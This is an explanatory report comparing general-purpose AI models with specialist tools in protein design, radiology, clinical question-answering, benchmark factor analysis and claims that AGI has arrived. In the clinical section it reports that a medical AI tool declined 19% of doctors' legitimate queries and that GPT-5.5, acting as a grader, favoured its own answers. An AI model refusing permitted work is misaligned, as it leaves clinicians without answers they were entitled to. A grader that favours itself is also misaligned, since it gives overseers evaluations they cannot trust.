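- **The general-purpose model catches up.** OpenAI's research model is the best evidence for this, because it did better than RFdiffusion without calling a specialist to generate its designs. The evidence is still limited to computer tests, and the laboratory trial of new binders relied on specialists for sequences and selection.
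- **The general-purpose model calls the specialist as a tool.** This has the strongest laboratory evidence for designing binders, with 354 successes across 14 targets. Even OpenAI's trial was partly of this kind, since GPT-6.2 handled one stage and specialist models handled others.

For now, the evidence best supports designing proteins with a general-purpose model that calls specialist tools. This could remain true even if general-purpose models match the specialists' abilities, because a specialist may do the same calculation for less money. A model that can predict a structure through pages of reasoning might still call AlphaFold.

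A fair test of whether a general-purpose model has caught up would compare the model working alone, the same model with specialist tools, and human experts with those tools. Each would have the same targets, laboratory, computing budget and number of designs. Some targets should have no published binders, so that memory would help less. The test should also measure more than binding, because a useful medicine has to be stable and safe, avoid affecting other proteins, and have the intended effect in the body. Neither OpenAI's new binders nor Claude's have yet passed tests of these other properties.

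## Medicine: automated tasks, surviving jobs, and general-purpose models against medical tools

Hospitals pay doctors to read scans, whereas no employer ever paid people to predict protein shapes by looking at sequences. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". In the fuller quotation given by Inside Story, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

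Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that the two other AI pioneers on stage, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would interpret scans without human help from his advice about training. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans other doctors would order, and whether a hospital could safely and legally rely on a machine's reading. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton has since said the forecast was only about image analysis.

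### Radiology ten years later

By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,230 of them in radiology. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

The number of practicing radiologists in the United States also grew, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, though that figure comes from a survey of only about 177 radiologists. Job openings also suggest strong demand. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and 1,470 of these had been open for more than 60 days. A doctor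 who began a six-year residency in 2016 despite Hinton's warning would have finished in 2022 and entered a job market short of radiologists.

These figures show that the advice was bad, but they are little evidence of whether machines can read scans, because demand for scans rose for other reasons. Radiologists' caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Older people need more imaging, and Issue Number One (2026) describes emergency doctors who order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If AI had made every radiologist 10% faster over the same period, hospitals would still have needed more of them.

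### How a tool learns one finding

CheXNet, released in 2017, is a well-known example of an image classifier. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and it can detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Developers build this kind of tool in five steps:

1. They collect images and label each one according to whether it shows the finding.
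2. They feed an image to a neural network, which turns the brightness of the pixels into a score between 0 and 1.
3. They compare the score with the label and adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeat this over all the images many times.
4. They choose a threshold above which the tool raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms.
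5. They test the tool on images they held back from training.

The result answers one question about one type of image. A pneumonia classifier won't flag even an obvious broken rib unless its developers also trained it on labelled fractures. Mousa, quoted by Gans, explains that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Some hospitals buy platforms that run many models together, but the output is still a list of separate answers. For rare conditions, there may be too few labelled images to train a model.

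### Why accuracy can fall at another hospital

Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital, according to the summary of Mousa's article in Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. One cause is that models can reduce their training error by using any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the disease.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and the images from this machine look slightly different. These patients are more likely to have pneumonia, so the network can improve its score by recognising the machine. The held-back test images come from the same hospital, so the test doesn't reveal the problem. The clue is worthless at a second hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, but a radiologist who moved there wouldn't have to relearn what pneumonia looks like.

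A tool can also become less useful where a disease is rarer, even if it recognises the disease just as well. Suppose a tool catches 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients, both in an emergency department and in a clinic. In the emergency department, 20 of every 100 patients have pneumonia, so the tool raises 18 true alarms and 8 false ones, and 69% of its alarms are right. In the clinic, only 2 of every 100 have it, so the tool raises about 2 true alarms and 10 false ones, and doctors will probably learn to ignore it.

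Developers can reduce these failures by training on images from many hospitals, and a hospital can test a tool on its own patients before relying on it. Updates also help, though Mousa says that a developer who retrains an approved model needs new approval. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian mammograms to compare two versions of a tool that scores each examination from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but it was no better on the cancers that appeared between screenings.

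### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that a narrow tool can help in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard group of 52,872 women, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group of 53,043 women, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists look for cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

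This rule explains most of the saving in work. Reading 100 examinations twice takes 200 readings. If about a tenth of the examinations get the top score, the AI arrangement takes about 110 readings, with 90 examinations read once and 10 read twice, a reduction of about 45%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a measured reduction of 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. A system that missed more cancers at screening should have a higher rate. The researchers decided in advance to count the AI arrangement as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more.

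| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

*AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI arrangement therefore passed the test, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers, since the data are also consistent with an 18% increase. The false-positive rates come from RACGP.

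The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. The AI group had about 75 more than the standard group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found after the next screening was due, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis. It leads to unnecessary treatment and inflates the share of cancers found at screening. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks overdiagnosis is an unlikely explanation, because most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could provide a better answer, because the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds if the AI helped to find them early.

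MASAI shows that software with a single skill can take over most of the second reader's work. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not test the software alone. Such trials are rare. Only 34 of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 had links to registered prospective trials, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, and in radiology the share was 0.3%. Makers bring about 96% of AI devices to the American market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial.

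### Which parts of the job the tools cover

Reading images takes up about 36% of a radiologist's time, by Mousa's figures. The remaining tasks are much less automated:

| Task | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| Interpret a scan | Look for one finding per model |
| Decide which scans to read first | Move likely emergencies up the queue |
| Write the report | Draft the conclusions or a summary for a doctor to check |
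| Review orders and adjust how a scan is done | Little |
| Supervise examinations | Little, apart from improving image quality |
| Discuss results with doctors and patients | Little |
| Carry out procedures guided by images | Little |
| Teach trainees and technologists | Little |

According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, current uses of AI include sorting scans, improving images and summarising reports. The company Rad AI says its report-writing software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift.

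The time shares limit how much radiologists can gain from faster reading. If AI halved the time spent on images and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, a radiologist could handle 1 / 0.82 = 1.22 times as many scans, a 22% increase that is slightly less than the 25% growth in caseloads. If reading took no time, a radiologist could handle 1.56 times as many.

Rules and liability also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Private insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients at once. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospitals, believes that AI could already replace many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes this view and rejects it.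 A stronger objection to Katz's view is that a radiologist has to catch everything on a scan, while each cleared tool covers very little of it. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Smithsonian magazine that even a tool that is more reliable than a radiologist on average will make some mistakes that people would not. Someone has to find those few mistakes among many correct answers.

Gans finds the survival of radiologists' jobs reassuring for other workers, since radiology looked unusually exposed to automation. That seems too optimistic. Licensing, payment rules that require a human signature, and growing demand from an ageing population help protect radiologists' jobs, but people who write product descriptions have none of these protections.

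### General-purpose models and clinical questions

In radiology, narrow tools seem to succeed at narrow tasks. But doctors also ask AI questions in ordinary language, such as whether two drugs are safe together, and general-purpose models have often answered these better than tools built for medicine.

Scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, give a rough history of how general-purpose models compare with medical ones. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with additional medical training, scored 86.5%. Later that year Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 with careful prompting and no additional medical training.

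In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a broader comparison in *Nature Medicine*. They tested three general-purpose models and two tools sold to clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. As Dennstädt reports in *Medicine*, an article on the German technology site heise, the study had three parts:

- 500 questions from MedQA.
- 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors.
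- 100 anonymised queries that NYU Langone's doctors had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve American physicians graded the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, and three physicians graded each answer.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' own queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
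| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summary | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Some of these gaps are small. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The physicians also found no statistically significant difference in safety, although they often commented that OpenEvidence had left out something important. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the doctors' queries, while the general-purpose models declined 1–3%.

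The first two tests are also the weaker ones. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers objected that the general-purpose models had probably seen the published answers during training. Oermann and colleagues added the doctors' queries in response. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, finds the queries the most convincing part of the study, but notes that general-purpose models write more fluently, which may raise their grades.

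OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleges that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper came after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

### A second study with the opposite result

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence to general-purpose models. In the study, 149 physicians, each working in their own specialty, compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's largest lead was for the quality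 of its sources, where it scored +39.

This study has its own problems. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although the researchers have no affiliation with the company and agreed on the plan in advance. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't. GPT-5.5 may also have lost points for brevity, since its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons and graders tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

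In both studies, the type of tool that won may have had an advantage because the questions came from doctors who used it. NYU Langone's questions came from doctors using GPT, and Feng and colleagues' came from doctors using OpenEvidence. People may learn what each tool is good for and ask it suitable questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center, does this deliberately, using OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

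But the source of the questions cannot fully explain why the studies disagree, because their results also differ on HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed by at least 14 points in the New York study by Oermann's team, yet physicians preferred its answers on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues used. Oermann's team used a panel of AI models to grade the answers, and AI graders can be biased. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, but the AI graders in their study mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. The difference may come from scoring answers one at a time instead of in pairs, or from changes to OpenEvidence between the tests. In September 2026 a new OpenEvidence model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

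General-purpose models can therefore match or beat medical tools on some realistic questions, but neither kind is reliably better. No one has shown that either kind improves patients' health, and Ghassemi considers the evidence for that insufficient for all of these systems. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, researchers at least counted cancers in the women who took part.

### Why breadth may help more with questions than with images

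A doctor might ask which antibiotic to give an elderly patient who has a urinary infection, takes the blood thinner warfarin and is allergic to penicillin. To answer well, a model must know that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect, but it must also understand the question, keep track of three constraints, weigh the risks and explain the choice clearly. Only the drug facts are specifically medical, and general-purpose models learn many of those from medical texts. This resembles the example of ten office tasks that all required reading, where one broad system needed much less training than ten specialized ones.

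Oermann and colleagues suspect that the general-purpose models benefited from more training data and faster development, but they can't be sure because the companies keep the designs secret. OpenEvidence is also a language model, so the comparison is between more and less specialised language models rather than between a chatbot and something like CheXNet. A developer could isolate the effect of breadth by running the paired test suggested for driving, with medical texts in place of driving data.

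Ordinary text contains much less of what a mammogram reader needs. An early tumour may be a faint patch in a large image, and text about tumours can't teach a network exactly how that patch differs from normal tissue. Most scans are in hospital archives, not on the public web. Readers must also be very precise, because only about five or six women in every thousand have a cancer that screening will find.

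Broad training can help with images, though. ASCO AI in Oncology's *From Task-Specific Tools to Generalist Models* (2026) describes a review of large medical models. On 31 tasks with microscope images of tissue, models trained on images and other data, such as text, consistently beat those trained on images alone, and the variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. On scans, the models detected cancer with 80–94% accuracy, depending on the type, but were much worse at predicting how patients would fare. They scored between 0.52 and 0.70 on those predictions, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

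### The case for specialist tools

A hospital may prefer a specialist tool even when a general-purpose model is equally accurate. CheXNet is free and runs on a single consumer graphics card, so a hospital can process X-rays on its own computers without paying for each one or sending patients' images to another company. Privacy is a weaker reason to choose a specialist tool for answering medical questions. OpenEvidence, one such tool, is also an outside service, and vendors sell hospital versions of general-purpose models that they advertise as complying with American health privacy law.

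Narrow tools have a clearer advantage in validation. If a tool only reports whether a mammogram looks suspicious, a hospital can run it on 10,000 old mammograms with known outcomes and count the errors. A chatbot accepts any question and can answer it in many ways, so testers can check only a sample and have to argue about what counts as a good answer. A hospital could restrict a general-purpose model to one task and test it on that, but would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

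Regulators also work this way, authorising each device for a stated use. Mesko found no device on the FDA's list in September 2026 that used a large language model or other generative AI, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate such devices. The absence of general-purpose models from the list therefore reflects regulation more than ability. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement, reports that in November the agency gave "breakthrough" status to software that drafts radiology reports using a broadly trained imaging model. This status speeds up a review but isn't an authorisation. If the FDA authorises the software, one system could draft the description that radiologists now write themselves, which dozens of single-finding classifiers together cannot do.

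## Whether ability at one task predicts ability at others

An employer who hires someone with a first-class degree in physics can expect them to write a clear email and check an invoice. Nobody would expect the same of Deep Blue or AlphaFold. General-purpose models do many tasks, but can be excellent at one and poor at another. A buyer who sees a model score well on a medical exam would therefore like to know whether it will also be good with contracts. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people's ability at one task predicts their ability at others, and researchers now apply their methods to AI models.

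### How psychologists infer a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. For example, people who reason better than average usually also have larger vocabularies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence*. To summarise the pattern, psychologists give several tests to many people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people, called the first principal component. If every test has a positive weight, psychologists treat this sum as a general factor, or g.

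When every pair of tests has the same correlation, the first principal component's share of the variation in scores is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, where k is the number of tests and r is the correlation. For four tests with a correlation of 0.4, the share is (1 + 3 × 0.4) / 4 = 55%, compared with 25% if the tests were uncorrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40–60% in human data.

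This factor describes differences between people, not how much any of them can do. If everyone got full marks on all four tests, their scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no factor, even though everyone would have broad abilities. A strong factor can also appear in a group of people who are all bad at everything, as long as some are worse than others. So finding a general factor among AI models would not show that any of them is a general AI.

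Finding the factor also doesn't establish what causes it. Krakauer separates the factor, as a statistical summary of the correlations, from the idea that a single mental capacity produces them. Some psychologists accept the summary but reject the single capacity. They argue that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use, or that growth in one ability helps others grow during childhood.

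### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Krakauer cites an early example by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who used 591 language models and interpreted the common factor as achievement rather than intelligence. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among others, and found that the first three components together explained about 97% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) repeated the analysis with newer benchmarks.

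| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are mostly higher than the human ones, but they are hard to compare with each other because they depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used only benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component captured about half the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much weaker component. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

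A common factor is useful if it predicts results researchers have not yet seen. Ruan and colleagues fitted a formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. The predictions were accurate, even though they relied on simple benchmarks that did not test agent tasks.

But all of these studies sampled language models, most of them intended for many uses. If the samples had included Stockfish, AlphaFold and CheXNet, each with one excellent score and zeros elsewhere, the correlations would have been weaker. Epoch AI warns that its general index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own domain. Predictions can also fail for general-purpose models. GPT-5.5 loses badly to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct at chess, though it scores higher on other benchmarks.

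### A formula for predicting scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The researchers estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The models did not all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as there was enough overlap.

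The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 6% and GPT-5 61%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on one test and 55 on the other, so a jump in a single score is a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

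The formula can also be used to estimate a model's capability from its score. If a new model scores 90% on WinoGrande, its capability is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, and it should score about 29% on the invented benchmark. In practice researchers would use several scores, because a small error in a score near the top of a test causes a large error in the estimated capability.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing faults in real software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities and that benchmarks are far from covering the full range of economically useful tasks. An employer can find the difficulty and slope of its own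 task only by trying several models on it.

### Shared data, scale and release dates

Models can show a strong common factor even when the underlying abilities have nothing to do with each other. Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Older model 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Newer model 1 | 80 | 90 |
| Newer model 2 | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between ability at mathematics and ability at law across all four models is 0.95. But within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. Developers could have produced this pattern by working on the two subjects separately for several years.

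Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but cautions that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates. Almost any test would rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers train with known benchmarks in mind. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among the latest ones. That would fit models becoming more specialised, but the latest group contained only four models.

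Scale is another likely cause. Within a family of models that differ mainly in size, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) concludes that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model that accounts for size separately.

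The factor is still useful. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well, because older children have bigger feet and read better. But it wouldn't help a teacher find the best reader in one class. Similarly, a buyer can use the common factor to predict that this year's large models will beat those of 2023 at most tasks, but it is much less help in choosing between three models released in the same month.

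Abilities could also rise together because training a bigger model on more text improves even those that nobody worked on directly. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence for it.

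Testing models on something unusual can help tell these worlds apart, though outsiders rarely know what a model has been trained on. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only an image of the boxes, and 0.99 when also given a text description that contained no new information. Eleven people averaged 0.90, though unlike the models, they had no record of their earlier moves.

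Models' combined scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on ordinary benchmarks, but for one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, the correlation was only 0.09. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a general factor can predict average performance across many tasks well and still fail to predict performance on a particular one. If the world is mostly contingent, models will improve little at an unusual office task that no developer has trained for, even as their scores rise elsewhere.

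### A hand-built contest strategy and a model without one

Programming contests provide a direct comparison between specialised engineering and a more broadly capable model. El-Kishky and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, report how three of OpenAI's systems performed. The first, o1, was a model trained to reason before answering. For the second, o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 further training on programming and engineers designed a strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students:

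1. Split each problem into the parts that earn separate marks.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each part.
3. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has also written, and group the programs whose outputs match.
4. Rank the groups, with penalties for programs that fail tests.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

The third system, o3, was a later model that used no such strategy. It received each problem whole and made about 1,000 attempts, and the researchers submitted the 50 that used the most computation. In these attempts, o3 often wrote a second program, simple but slow, to check the answers of its faster one. The engineers had not designed this method, which emerged during training.

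| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | IOI 2024 points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The hand-built strategy helped o1-ioi, but o3 did much better without it. When the researchers let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362.14, and a gold medal required about 360. So o1-ioi could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the strategy failed to select them.

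The comparison shows that engineers can spend months on methods for one task and then find that the next model does better without them. This is a risk for any company deciding whether to build a specialist system. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the strategy, because o3 also had much more training, and the researchers did not report how o3 would have done with the strategy added. It also does not show that broad training beats specialised training, since a large part of o3's reinforcement learning may have been on programming.

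o3's CodeForces rating put it in the top 0.2% of competitors. Some of this skill carried over to practical work. On a benchmark of real software faults, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. The skill did not carry over nearly as well to chess. In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, o3 on its low setting played only a little better than the average Chess.com user.

### Ten abilities and one total

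Another approach is to measure separate abilities and require all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

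| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 therefore has an uneven profile, with full marks in two abilities and zero in the one a person uses to remember what a colleague said yesterday. These scores don't apply to GPT-6, which OpenAI released a year later.

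Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights to reward breadth, but concede that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that researchers should disclose such choices because they are separate from the theory of human abilities, which psychologists did not develop to judge AI. Graders also have some discretion, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions.

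A total can conceal serious weaknesses. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number, while the geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Consider three imaginary systems, scored from 0 to 100 on each of the ten abilities:

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on all ten | 60 | 60 |
| 100 on five and 20 on five | 60 | 45 |
| 100 on six and 0 on four | 60 | 0 |

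The geometric mean is a better guide when a task needs every ability, because a strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. But it can be too sensitive to one low score. A system with nine scores of 100 and one of 1 has a geometric mean of 63, which drops to 0 if the lowest score falls to 0. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0 because they score 0 on long-term memory, and this would hide the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

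The profile is also more useful to an employer. Answering a supplier's email takes reading, writing and some knowledge, so a system that can't recognise a rhythm may do it well, but managing the same supplier for a year takes memory. The researchers say their score measures human-level abilities and does not directly predict automation.

They also warn that workarounds can make a system look more general than it is. A model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. This is a fair warning when judging whether a machine has human abilities, but if the question is whether it can do a task, a workaround is fine as long as it is reliable and affordable. Rereading everything becomes expensive and error-prone when the work lasts for weeks, so that workaround will fail on some jobs even if it works on short tasks.

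### Claims that general AI has arrived

Some researchers think general AI arrived before any model performed about equally well across tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates it to the first large language models. Like Morris and colleagues, he treats generality and level of ability as separate, so an early language model could be general without being very good. Predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world, and a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. This is a reasonable use of "general", but a model that is general in this sense may not do any of those tasks well enough for someone to pay for the work.

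In February 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI was already here. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the article as an example of the confusion over the term, and reject the view that language alone is enough for intelligence. They point to a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The test is a strong objection if general AI must be able to do physical work. It is weaker against definitions limited to cognitive tasks, since a paralysed person can't make coffee either. But the test also measures whether a system can adapt to an unfamiliar place, an ability that doesn't require a body.

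ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of adaptation, because a system has to work out the goal of each unfamiliar environment without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The first score is better for comparing models, but the second is a better measure of what Astra can do, because a customer has no reason to make it discard its reasoning after every move. The setup alone changed the score by 37 points, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that a model lacks an ability.

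Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This makes it hard to maintain that such models can only repeat what they learned in training. But the organisers caution that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The AI researcher Joscha Bach says in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a system makes in a new environment but not its earlier experience, while Chollet's definition of intelligence counts both.

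In September 2026, after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society, which compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Both lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. The critic Gary Marcus responded to Huang by citing a test that Marcus had devised with Miles Brundage, in which success at eight of ten very different tasks counts as strong evidence of generality.

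Astra's other results are impressive but don't settle the question. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty, these scores would need to be compared with people's scores on the same tests to show whether Astra's abilities are uneven. AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for several of the older tests in its comparison.

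Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, told Musser that Astra does only things he could do, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first criticism is odd for a system meant to match human abilities, especially since his own are well above the median, and an employer might be satisfied with the same work done faster.

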